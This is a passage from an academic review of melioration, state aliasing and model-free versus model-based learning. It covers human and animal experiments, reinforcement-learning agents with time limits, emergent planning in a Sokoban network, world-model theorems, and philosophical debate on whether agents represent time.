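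*The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning* (Zaval and Gureckis, 2010) used a version in which the short-term robot produced 10 more points than the long-term robot on any one trial. Each choice of the long-term robot raised the output of both robots by about 8 points for the next nine trials. Always choosing the short-term robot would yield 40 points per trial, compared with 100 for always choosing the long-term robot. A learner that knew these effects would choose the long-term robot at any discount factor above about 0.56 per trial. As in the addiction example, a one-state Q-learner would choose the short-term robot whatever its discount factor.

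Zaval and Gureckis also varied how many states the lights distinguished. They ran 500 trials with each of 192 students and analysed the results of 180:

| Display | What it reveals | People |
|---|---|---|
| No lights | Nothing | 44 |
| Two lights | One light for each half of the ten states | 45 |
| Five lights in a circle | Each light stands for two states, five steps apart | 45 |
| Ten lights | One light for each state | 46 |

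People with ten lights chose the long-term robot significantly more often than those with two or five. This is good evidence that state aliasing can impair human choice, because the payoffs were the same in every group and only the display differed.

People with ten lights did somewhat better than people with none, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). The group with no lights did no worse than the groups with two or five, although it should have done worst if aliasing were all that mattered. People without lights may have used their memory of past choices to form their own states, while people with misleading lights relied on the lights. If so, a designer may do more harm by giving a learner a poor set of states than by giving it none.

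The five lights were particularly misleading because the same light could mean a low output or a fairly high one. In a second experiment with 40 students, Zaval and Gureckis compared this display with one in which each of the five lights stood for two neighbouring states. On average, students chose the long-term robot about equally often with the two displays, in 52 and 54 per cent of trials. But some students with the original display spent a lot of time in the sixth state, where the light returned to the position that had first meant the lowest output. They seem to have been trying to stop the light from moving further into positions they associated with low output, although moving on would have earned them more.

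Lights can help people separate states, and Otto, Gureckis and colleagues (2009), in *Navigating through abstract decision spaces*, found that people also use them to predict payoffs in states they have not yet reached. If output rises each time the light moves right, a person may guess that it will keep rising. Such guesses helped when the payoffs continued the pattern and hurt when they didn't. A Q-table can't make them, because what it learns in one state doesn't change its estimates for another. Function approximation can, but it can also be wrong when the payoffs break the pattern.

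Gureckis and Love also found that noise in the lights impaired people's choices more than a similar amount of noise in the payoffs. This fits the view that people need to know the state before they can make good use of the rewards.

More information about rewards can make people's choices worse. In *You don't want to know what you're missing*, Otto and Love (2010) told people after each choice what the other option would have paid, and people then chose the long-term option much less often. Denrell found that the same kind of information can help learners recover from bad luck. In a task like Farming on Mars, however, the information is accurate but incomplete. People see on every trial that the short-term option pays more, but they are never shown that their earlier choices lowered both payoffs.

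Feedback about the overall result doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization* (Neth, Sims and Gray, 2006), people who received it continued to meliorate. *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours* (2018) reports an experiment with 141 students in which a display of recent choices and rewards was also not enough. But students did learn the best choice when the display listed the choices and rewards separately for each option, which let them see how each option's payoff changed over time.

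### When melioration is a reasonable conclusion

Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, argue that people may meliorate even if they reason well from everything they have seen. The experimenter knows that past choices affect payoffs, but the participant has to find this out. In their experiment, 12 students made 800 choices between two buttons, each of which paid either 2 cents or nothing. If n of the last ten choices had gone to the long-term button, the chances of a reward were

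long-term button: (2/3) × (n/10)

short-term button: 1/3 + (2/3) × (n/10)

Always choosing the long-term button would earn $10.67 on average, and always choosing the short-term button would earn $5.33. The students earned an average of $7.72. Seven students significantly favoured the short-term button, three favoured the long-term button, and two favoured neither.

Sims and colleagues then asked what an ideal Bayesian learner would have believed after seeing each student's actual choices and rewards. The learner has to infer how many past choices matter, which sequences of choices amount to the same state, and how often each button gives a reward in each state. There are 1,024 sequences of ten choices but only 11 states that affect the rewards. The learner starts by treating every number of relevant past choices from zero to ten as equally likely. It also expects many sequences to be equivalent,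 but doesn't know which ones.

During roughly the first 200 choices, the most probable hypothesis was that past choices didn't matter, which is the one-state representation that makes a Q-learner meliorate. Even after 800 choices, there was not enough evidence to establish that the last ten choices mattered. Halfway through the experiment, the experience of about half of the students would have led an ideal learner to conclude that always choosing the short-term button was the best policy and always choosing the long-term button the worst.

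The pattern is hard to see because most people switch between the two buttons. Someone who chooses at random will usually have made between three and seven long-term choices in the last ten. The chance of a reward from either button therefore usually stays within about 13 percentage points of its average. It takes many presses to notice a change of that size, because each press produces only a win or nothing. Meanwhile, the short-term button gives a reward 67 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the long-term button.

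This makes it harder to infer from melioration that a learner is irrational or model-free. The ideal learner considers many possible models of the world, yet can make the same choice as a one-state Q-learner. But Sims and colleagues take each student's past choices as given, and don't claim that the students explored as well as they could have. With 800 choices, a student could have tried each button 30 times in a row. Over the last 20 presses of each run, the long-term button would have paid about 13 times and the short-term button about 7.

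The conclusion also depends on the learner's initial expectations. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that a learner who began by thinking the true rule more likely would find it sooner. The argument doesn't fully explain the money machine experiments, where the payoffs weren't random and some people continued to meliorate after reading the correct rule. They might have distrusted the experimenters, but several people stated a good rule themselves and still didn't follow it.

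### Working for food that has lost its value

Outcome devaluation tests more directly whether an animal relies on stored values. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats the food. The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it no longer produces food.

Once the food has lost its value, a model-based rat stops pressing the lever because it knows that pressing leads to that food. A model-free rat goes on pressing for a while because it hasn't pressed the lever since the food lost its value, so its stored value for pressing hasn't changed. The experimenter withholds the food because a single taste of it after a press could teach the model-free rat that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

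Rats gradually stop pressing when it earns no food, even if they still want the food, so the experimenter compares the rats whose food has lost its value with others whose food has kept it. If both groups press equally often, the change in value has not affected pressing.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported that rats pressed a lever less after the food they had earned by pressing it was associated with illness. To rule out a general loss of appetite or energy, they also gave the rats another food that didn't depend on pressing. Making that food unpleasant had less effect on how much the rats pressed. The rats had apparently learned which food the lever produced and used this knowledge to choose whether to press it.

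Adams found the following year that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the reward lost value, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing much as before. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that this happens because the brain has both kinds of learner and relies on the one whose estimates are less uncertain. In their account, the model makes better use of scarce experience early in training. After long training, the stored values have become reliable, so the animal can use them without recalculating.

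By this account, a well-trained animal can act irrationally only if the world has changed since its training. While the food keeps its value, the stored estimate matches the model's. The prediction also depends on how the animal represents its state. If being hungry and being full are different states for the rat, a learned value of 10 for pressing when hungry does not apply to pressing when full. A model-free rat that had practised in both states could therefore stop pressing as soon as it was full.

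Experiments on people have had mixed results. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press buttons for chocolates or corn snacks, and then had them eat one of the two until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that food, but people with three days of training did not.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing this effect. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extended training. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues published a preregistered study by four laboratories that also found no overall effect of training length. An exploratory analysis suggested that longer training made less stressed people more habitual, while more stressed people were habitual from the start. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs testing in new data.

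People may have habits that they can suppress if they have time to think. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues trained people to press a different key for each of several symbols and then changed some of the pairings. When people had to respond very quickly, those who had trained for a long time often pressed the old key. With a little more time, they pressed the new one. A devaluation test that allows people to respond at their own pace could therefore miss a habit. But a tendency to press an old key is not necessarily evidence of a stored value, since a person could acquire it just by repeating the action.

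### The two-step task

Daw and colleagues introduced a task in 2011 designed to detect both kinds of learning in every choice. A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to room X 70 per cent of the time and to room Y otherwise, while for B the chances are reversed. In either room the person makes a second choice, which may produce a reward. The chances of reward change slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

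Suppose someone chooses B, happens to reach room X and wins. A model-free learner that credits the first choice with the final reward will be more likely to choose B again. A model-based learner will raise its estimate of room X's value, and A usually leads to X. If that estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the estimate for Y stays at 0.5, A is worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56, so the model-based learner will choose A.

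| What happened last time | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | Repeat the first choice | Repeat |
| Usual room, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual room, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Unusual room, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

The 17 people in Daw and colleagues' experiment each made about 200 first choices, which showed a mixture of the two patterns. People were more likely to repeat a choice after a reward, but this tendency was weaker when the choice had led to the unusual room. The researchers concluded that people combine model-free and model-based values. Many later studies used the task to compare groups, for example to test whether people with compulsive habits plan less.

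People might have relied on stored values because planning wasn't worth the effort. In the original task, a planner earns hardly more than a model-free learner. In 2017, Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman therefore used a version in which planning did increase earnings. Some trials began with one pair of spaceships and others with a second pair. In each pair, one ship always flew to the first planet and the other to the second, so what a person learned after choosing from one pair was also useful when choosing from the other.

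A planner can use this fact immediately. If the first planet becomes more rewarding, both ships that go there become better choices. A model-free learner has a separate estimate for each of the four ships, and raising one doesn't change the others. It fails because its states are too fine, unlike the one-state learner in the addiction example, which failed because its state was too coarse. A learner that treated the two pairs as the same choice could do well without planning.

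Kool and colleagues told people before some trials that the reward would be multiplied by five, and people planned more on those trials. In a version like the original task, where planning brought little benefit, higher stakes did not increase planning. People therefore seem to weigh the benefits of planning against its effort. If so, someone who relies on stored values when the stakes are small may be making sensible use of limited time and attention.

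Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged the basic interpretation in 2020. They gave people more detailed instructions and a story that explained each part of the task. In one version, people first chose between two magic carpets. Each carpet was meant to fly to a particular mountain, but the wind sometimes blew it to the other one. People given these instructions made choices that looked almost entirely model-based, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning.

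Feher da Silva and Hare also showed by simulation that a purely model-based learner can appear to mix model-based and model-free learning if its model is wrong. Suppose someone believes that reaching the unusual room partly depends on how they make the first choice. After B leads to a reward in room X, they might repeat B because they wrongly expect it to lead there again. The usual analysis would count this as model-free. Many participants misunderstood the task in important ways, so at least some of the apparent evidence for model-free learning came from planning with a bad model.

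Conversely, a model-free learner with a richer set of states can be mistaken for a planner, as Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015. If its state at the first step includes where it last received a reward, it can learn by trial and error that A is a good choice after a reward in room X, and B after a reward in room Y. After enough practice, it will switch from B to A at the same moment as a model-based learner, although it never calculates where either option leads.

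The two-step task can thus distinguish the methods only if the experimenter knows which states the person is using. Akam and colleagues' alternative is less likely in a short experiment with people who haven't practised the task, because the learner needs many trials to discover these rules. The problem is more serious for animals, which often need weeks of training before they can do the task.

### Habits without stored values

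Some researchers doubt that a slow, automatic part of human learning stores values. In a model that Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019, a goal-directed system first chooses an action because of its reward. Each repetition then strengthens a habit of taking that action, whether or not a reward follows. After long training, the person may keep taking the action when the reward has lost its value, as Adams's rats did. The habit can produce this behavior without storing an estimate of the reward.

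Anne Collins argued in 2025 that a similar process could explain learning that researchers usually attribute to a model-free learner. She reanalysed experiments in which people learned by trial and error which key to press for each picture. Their choices fitted a combination of short-term memory of recent successes and a slower habit process, which strengthens whatever action the person has just taken. Because people use memory to repeat rewarded actions, the habit usually comes to favour those actions too. Together, the two can produce the gradual improvement that a Q-learner would show, although a person relying on habit alone couldn't learn which action earns more.

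This distinction matters for choices over time because a habit that depends only on repetition stores no values, so it cannot pass value back from a later reward to an earlier action the way a Q-learner does. Such a habit can become far-sighted only if something else first makes the person choose the far-sighted action often enough. The tasks that Collins reanalysed gave feedback right after each key press, so they don't show whether people use stored values when rewards come later.

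## Tests of trained artificial agents

Much of the uncertainty about people and animals comes from not knowing which states they use or what they compute before they choose. Researchers who train an artificial agent set its reward, know what information it receives, and can read and change every number inside it. They have used this access to test what happens when an agent's state doesn't include the time, and whether an agent trained without a model still uses one to choose.

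### Agents that can't see the deadline

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues compared agents whose state included the time remaining in a task with agents whose state didn't. In their simplest task, the agent can stay in the starting state for no reward or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. It can't leave the trap, and every later step there gives a reward of -1.

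If the task ends after ten steps, jumping immediately earns 1 − 9 = −8, never jumping earns 0, and jumping on the tenth step earns 1. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn to wait for nine steps and then jump. The steps differ only in how much time is left, so an agent that doesn't see the time can't tell them apart, which is an example of state aliasing. The best that agent can do is never jump, because jumping at random would usually land it in the trap too early.

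In another task, a car is in a queue, nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 per cent of the time, but 10 per cent of the time it causes a crash that ends the trip. The only reward is for reaching the exit before time runs out.

Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one step left, the agent should overtake. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90 per cent of the time. Overtaking at both steps succeeds 88 per cent of the time, and staying in the queue at both succeeds 75 per cent of the time. An agent that can't see the time remaining has to treat both steps alike, so it can't reach 90 per cent. Pardo and colleagues' agents learned the best action for each position and time if they could see the time remaining. Those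 that couldn't see it settled on various worse strategies, depending on their random starting weights.

The agent could have planned its late switch to overtaking at the start, so it is dynamically consistent. Someone who watched the car without tracking the time might mistake the switch for a reversal of preference.

Leaving the time out of an agent's state can make its choices worse even if the best policy doesn't depend on the time. Pardo and colleagues placed a Q-learner on a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying still gives 0, and the task ends after three steps. The best policy is to go to the nearest goal if it is close enough and otherwise stay still, which depends only on the learner's position. But without the time in its state, the learner moves toward goals that it can't reach.

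The cell next to the larger reward has the correct value, 49. A learner that moves there from the cell before it updates its estimate using this 49, unless time has just run out, which happens about one time in three. With γ at 0.99, the estimate two moves from the goal is therefore

−1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × 49 = 31.3

The same calculation gives 19.7 three moves from the goal and 12.0 four moves from it. A learner four moves away can't reach the goal in three steps, so trying will just lose it about 3. The estimate of 12.0 is too high because it is built from the values of cells that the learner usually visits with more time left. Methods that average complete returns avoid this error, but they still can't solve the task with the trap.

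Pardo and colleagues also tested agents on 19 simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, using PPO, a model-free method that adjusts a network's policy directly, with help from learned values. Adding the remaining time to the input improved performance on several tasks. With γ at 0.99, agents without this input often performed about as well at first but then stopped improving. As they got better at staying upright, they reached the time limit more often, so the same posture was followed by very different returns. With γ at 1, their performance often collapsed.

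An example shows why the problem is worse for a more patient agent. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole upright, for up to 1,000 steps. With γ at 0.99, the value of an upright pole starts near 100 and is still about 95 with 300 steps left, so a single estimate is nearly right for most of the task. With γ at 1, the value falls steadily from 1,000 to 1, so no single estimate is close for most of the task.

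Designers often use time limits only to restart training from varied situations, even though the real task has no deadline. A simulated hopping robot that was given the time remaining learned to throw itself forward and fall at the end, which gained distance but would be disastrous if it had to keep going. So for tasks without a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues still counted the value of the next state when time ran out. Trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps.

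### Networks that keep their own time

If the time limit is fixed, an agent doesn't have to be told how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues point out that it could measure the time since the start itself. A recurrent network could keep this count in its memory.

*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) studied how trained agents with and without recurrent memory solve timing tasks, and found that their strategies differed from one another and from those of animals. An agent without memory could still keep time if its movements changed what it saw. For example, if it took one step to the right at every moment, its position would show how long it had been walking.

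Researchers can remove such outside help. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), agents watched a video one frame at a time and had to mark a regular interval, such as every fourth frame. Some agents trained on a blank video whose frames all looked the same, so they could time the interval only by using their memory.

Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Time-Scale Invariant Memory*, tested whether learned timing carries over to faster or slower versions of a task. In one task, modelled on an experiment with rats, an agent had to report whether an interval was one of three short ones or one of three long ones. They compared ordinary recurrent networks with a memory in which units become active one after another, each at a fixed multiple of the previous unit's time.

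If the units peak 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds after an event, doubling the duration of everything in the task shifts the pattern of activity by one unit, and later layers can learn to recognise the pattern wherever it appears. Agents with this memory learned well over a wide range of timescales, unlike agents with LSTM, a standard recurrent memory. The widening gaps between peaks resemble the lengthening states in Hussain Shuler's theory of animal timing. But Kabir and colleagues fixed the units' timing in advance, so the agent learned to use a representation of time that its designers had supplied.

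Kabir and colleagues also cite Lin and Richards (2021), who found that trained agents can develop units resembling the brain's "time cells" when a task requires memory. Time cells fire in sequence, each at its own moment after an event. The finding is further evidence that a network can form its own time states. Researchers are still studying how reliably networks do this, and *Chronocooked* (2026) introduces a benchmark for it.

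### A plan inside a model-free agent

A network that can carry information from one step to the next might also use it to plan. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. The training was model-free, and nothing in the network's design was specific to planning. But the network solved considerably more puzzles when given extra time to compute before its first move, as a planner would.

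Complicated rules of thumb might have produced this. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of this kind. They counted an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly.

Bush and colleagues studied a network that played on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. It had three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and it updated these numbers three times before each move. They trained probes to read two facts about a square from its 32 numbers in one layer: from which direction the player would next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe was a set of weighted sums, too simple to solve the puzzle itself. The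 probes predicted these future events far better than similar probes given only the board.

The predictions for all the squares, taken together, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a short route turned out to be blocked, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became better predictions of what the player later did, although the board hadn't changed.

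A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. A trial counted as a success only if the player solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random patterns of similar strength.

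| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | With random patterns | Player pushes a box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers stopped adding the direction once the player or box had started on the long route, and the network worked out the rest of the route. This is strong evidence that the routes guide its choices. Less direct evidence comes from the first 50 million steps of training, when the routes became readable at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra thinking time.

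In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained network of the same type and worked out much of how it builds a plan. One of them had also worked on Bush and colleagues' paper. Some of the numbers the network computes directly represent moves such as "push a box right from this square." Its learned weights extend a route by one square in the corresponding direction, so they contain part of a model of what each move does. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

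Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that carried the plan reduced the share of puzzles solved by 58 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for 37 other channels. The main mechanisms also appeared in four more networks trained from different random weights. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the kind of probe Bush and colleagues used had mixed the plan with numbers that merely accompany it. Changing the plan's own channels controlled the player's moves more reliably.

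In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), a team of AI research agents studied a trained Sokoban network without access to Bush and colleagues' findings or the web. Over three runs, the team recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. It was less successful at changing the network's plans, and it missed that the network plans from both ends. The result adds only a little support, because Chung is an author of both papers and the AI models may have seen Bush and colleagues' paper in their training data.

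Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. In Sokoban, the effects of a move are certain and mostly local, which suits a network that processes each square together with its neighbours.

### When an agent must have learned a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it can reach many different goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Others use the term more loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term also covers models that generate video.

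Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. It has the Markov property, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent accepts goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

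If P is the true probability of some transition, anyone who can observe the agent's choices for different goals can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The agent's first action must commit it to one of two goals, that the door opens at most k times in 100 presses or that it opens more than k times. If k is 20, a capable agent will choose "more than", and if k is 90 it will choose "at most". It switches when k is close to 70, so the switching point can be used to estimate the probability. For an agent with δ at 0.1, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 7 percentage points when n is 101, and within about 2 when n is 1,001.

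The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only outcomes on the next step. Such an agent may need to know which of two buttons is more likely to open a door, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent perfect at such goals need not reveal anything about the size of any single probability. The one-state Q-learner in the addiction example also chooses by immediate reward, so the theorem gives no reason to think it contains a model.

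The theorem also doesn't apply to an ordinary Q-learner with only one goal. In the first food example, the learner valued going for the large reward at 8. That value would have been the same if waiting had led to 20 items half the time and nothing otherwise, so the probability can't be worked out from the value alone. An agent needs a model to handle many goals because different goals depend on the same probabilities in different ways.

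Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that see only part of the state. The limit of 1/2 makes sense because an agent could choose between "at most k" and "more than k" by tossing a coin. It would then succeed half the time whatever the probability, which is always at least half as good as the best choice, without knowing anything about the door.

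*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that no realistic agent is so uniformly capable. It considers deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the current state and goal. If such an agent is imperfect, for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, at which it does worse than the theorem allows. A small weakness can add up over many sub-goals. For example, an agent 1 per cent less likely than the best agent to complete each of 100 steps has only about 37 per cent of the best agent's chance of completing them all.

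The objection weakens the claim that a capable agent must have a model of everything. It affects the theorem at a fixed n less, because that proof uses only n particular goals. Lu and colleagues prove the more limited result that if an agent performs well on goals that depend on one transition, it has an accurate estimate of that transition. An agent could therefore have an accurate model of a door it often uses and no model of what is behind another door.

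### Model-free training and model-free computation

"Model-free" can describe how an agent learns or how it chooses. An agent that uses a Q-table is model-free in both senses, but one that uses a recurrent network can be model-free in only one. Bush and colleagues' agent, for example, learned without a model but compares possible futures before it moves.

As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, their theorem shows that a policy contains the information in a model, not that the agent uses that information to plan. An agent could in principle have a memorised response to every goal. The Sokoban experiments do show agents using plans to choose actions, but only in a few kinds of network and task.

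A network that plans avoids some of the failures of tabular Q-learning. A Q-learner is slow to respond when its environment changes, but Bush and colleagues' agent could change its route as soon as walls appeared or disappeared mid-puzzle. The convergence theorem for Q-learning also requires the learner to try every action in every state. The agent doesn't need to do this, because it applies the same knowledge of pushing to every square. Taufeeque and colleagues' network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle after they strengthened the weights that extend routes.

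But the network can respond only to changes that appear in its input. If the designer stopped rewarding boxes on one target without changing how it looked, the network would keep pushing boxes there until further training changed its weights, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food that has lost its value. Planning also can't restore an option that the agent stopped trying too early in training, unless the network learned enough from other situations to predict that option's outcome.

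A learned planner doesn't necessarily plan for the reward it was trained on. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version of Sokoban, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the network's internal representation of a route doesn't weaken as the route gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the alternative. It therefore normally acts as though it had weighed the penalty for delay, but when the researchers interfered with this process, it took the longer of two routes.

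Planning also makes dynamic consistency harder to judge. The Sokoban network sometimes abandons a route after more computation, although nothing on the board has changed. This is inconsistent in the literal sense, but it happens because the extra computation exposed a flaw in the plan, whereas Strotz's spendthrift changes course because his preferences have shifted. An experimenter who saw only the moves could confuse the two. Giving the network more time before its first move would help to tell them apart, because it could then correct a faulty plan in advance, while a shift in preferences would still occur when the reward came near.

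## What the results say about rational agents

Even a Q-learner that has found the best policy makes no plans and has no beliefs about what its actions cause. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent could be rational, and the formal results bear on several of their arguments.

### Choosing well without representing time

Brown (2023), in *Inter‐temporal rationality without temporal representation*, analyses reinforcement learning algorithms and argues that an agent could be rational over time without representing time. Brown assumes two common views. One is that rationality over time consists in maximising total expected discounted utility. The other is that an agent can be sensitive to time without representing it, because representing time requires mental states with explicitly temporal content, such as that one event came before another or that a wait lasts ten seconds.

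In the food example, the trained learner waits for the large reward because it has stored a value of 8 for that option and only 4 for the small one. The 8 is discounted for the delay, but the learner would have stored the same value for eight items of food that came immediately, so it can't tell from the number how long the wait is, or whether there is one.

Watkins and Dayan's theorem extends this to every finite Markov world, as long as the rewards match the agent's utilities. None of its conditions requires the learner to represent time. But the learner must tell apart all the states that matter, and some of these may differ only in the time. In Pardo and colleagues' trap task, the agent should wait for nine steps and jump on the tenth, so it needs a different state for the tenth step. Whether Brown's conclusion covers such tasks depends on whether having states for elapsed time counts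 as representing time.

### Does keeping time count as representing it?

*Thinking in and about time* (Hoerl and McCormack, 2018) distinguishes two ways of dealing with change. A creature capable only of "temporal updating" has a model of the world as it is now. When something changes, it replaces the old information and keeps no record that things were once different. A creature capable of "temporal reasoning" has a model that includes other times, so it can represent what happened yesterday or what will happen tomorrow. Hoerl and McCormack think animals can only update, while adult humans can do both.

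They apply this to a well-known experiment with scrub jays, which prefer worms to peanuts. Some jays had learned that worms rot. These birds looked for worms they had hidden 4 hours earlier, but after 124 hours they looked for peanuts. One explanation is that the birds remembered hiding the worms and knew how long ago it was. Hoerl and McCormack suggest that hiding the worms could instead start an internal timer, which eventually removes "edible worms here" from the bird's model. The bird's behavior would then depend on elapsed time even though the bird never thought about the past.

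A creature that only updates can misrepresent the world if it learns about events in the wrong order. Suppose a keeper fills a box with food and later empties it, but the creature learns about the emptying first. It will then represent the box as full, whereas a creature that can reason about the order of events will work out that the box is empty.

Q-learning has a similar weakness. Suppose an option once paid 10 and now pays 3, and the learner's estimate starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. The estimate will be 4 if the learner processes the 10 and then the 3, but 5.75 if it processes them in the opposite order, because the update gives more weight to whichever reward it processes last. The convergence theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the world doesn't change, which makes old rewards as informative as new ones.

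In *Temporal updating, behavioral learning, and the phenomenology of time-consciousness*, Hayman and Huebner (2019) reply that models of reinforcement learning suggest that even temporal updating must have a minimal temporal structure. They are mainly concerned with experience. They argue that if a creature experienced a moving object only as present, it would experience a static object at each moment, and nothing would join these moments into an experience of motion.

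Temporal-difference learning has some temporal structure. To calculate a prediction error, the learner must keep its estimate for one state until it reaches the next, and swapping the two estimates would change the result.

In *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time*, their response to critics, Hoerl and McCormack (2019) argue that a creature can combine information from different moments without representing those moments. A car's speedometer shows a rate, which depends on where the car is at different times. But it doesn't represent a series of events, and a driver can respond to it without thinking about any other time. A prediction error is similar, since it is a single number that depends on two moments. Hayman and Huebner therefore seem right that updating has a temporal order, but it doesn't follow that the learner represents that order.

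A table with a separate row for each step of a wait can pass the same test. In the trap task, the table would have ten rows for the starting state. Shuffling the rows wouldn't change what the agent learns or chooses, as long as each step still used the same row. Nothing in the table makes row 3 earlier than row 4, or closer to row 4 than to row 9. The agent's counter works like the jays' timer, because it only determines which row is in use. By Hoerl and McCormack's standard, the agent doesn't represent time, so Brown's conclusion also covers tasks with a deadline.

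The case is less clear for a neural network that receives the time remaining as a number, as some of Pardo and colleagues' agents did. What it learns with 300 steps left also affects its estimates for 299, so scrambling the numbers would make learning harder. Such a network uses how close times are to each other, but it doesn't distinguish the tenth step of one episode from the tenth step of another. The philosopher John Campbell thinks animals have a similarly limited grasp of time. In his view, they can represent noon but have no use for the difference between noon today and noon yesterday.

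Hoerl and McCormack doubt that animals represent time even in Campbell's limited sense. An animal can use a map of space to travel to other places. Since it can't travel to other times, it can use a supposed map of time only to form the right expectation at the right moment.

Some experiments seem to show that animals combine intervals. Suppose an animal learns that cue B comes five seconds after cue A, and later that cue B comes two seconds after a reward. When cue A next appears, the animal expects a reward, although no reward has ever followed cue A. An ordinary temporal-difference learner would give cue A no value, because it passes value back to a cue only from rewards that come after it. So even if the animals don't represent time, they have learned something that this kind of learner can't.

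### Lives and choices that come only once

Hoerl and McCormack's account also suggests a limit to what an agent can achieve by trial and error. People who reason about time can think of their lives as a whole and consider how they want events to unfold. This matters most for choices they can't revisit, such as whether to have children or how much to save for a pension. The convergence theorem assumes unlimited tries, and Allen and Carroll's simulated savers needed many lifetimes of experience. An agent that gets only one attempt needs another way to judge its options, such as a model or what it has learned from similar choices.

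People may also care about the shape of their lives. Suppose someone would rather have three years that improve, worth 1, 2 and 3 to her, than three that decline, worth 3, 2 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the return is 5.23 for the improving years and 5.61 for the declining ones, so a learner rewarded only with each year's value would prefer the decline.

Hoerl and McCormack connect such concerns with reasoning about time, but a model-free learner could come to prefer an improving life without that reasoning. If its state included how good the previous year was, and its reward included a bonus of 1 for every improvement, the improving years would have a return of 6.94. The learner could then choose them without any idea of a life as a whole. It couldn't do so if its state left out the previous year, so what an agent can care about depends partly on how it divides the world into states.

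### Values in the way an agent divides the world

Aronowitz argues that the way an agent divides up possibilities is part of what the agent values. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks the rules about food matter, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because her old values survive in the options she considers.

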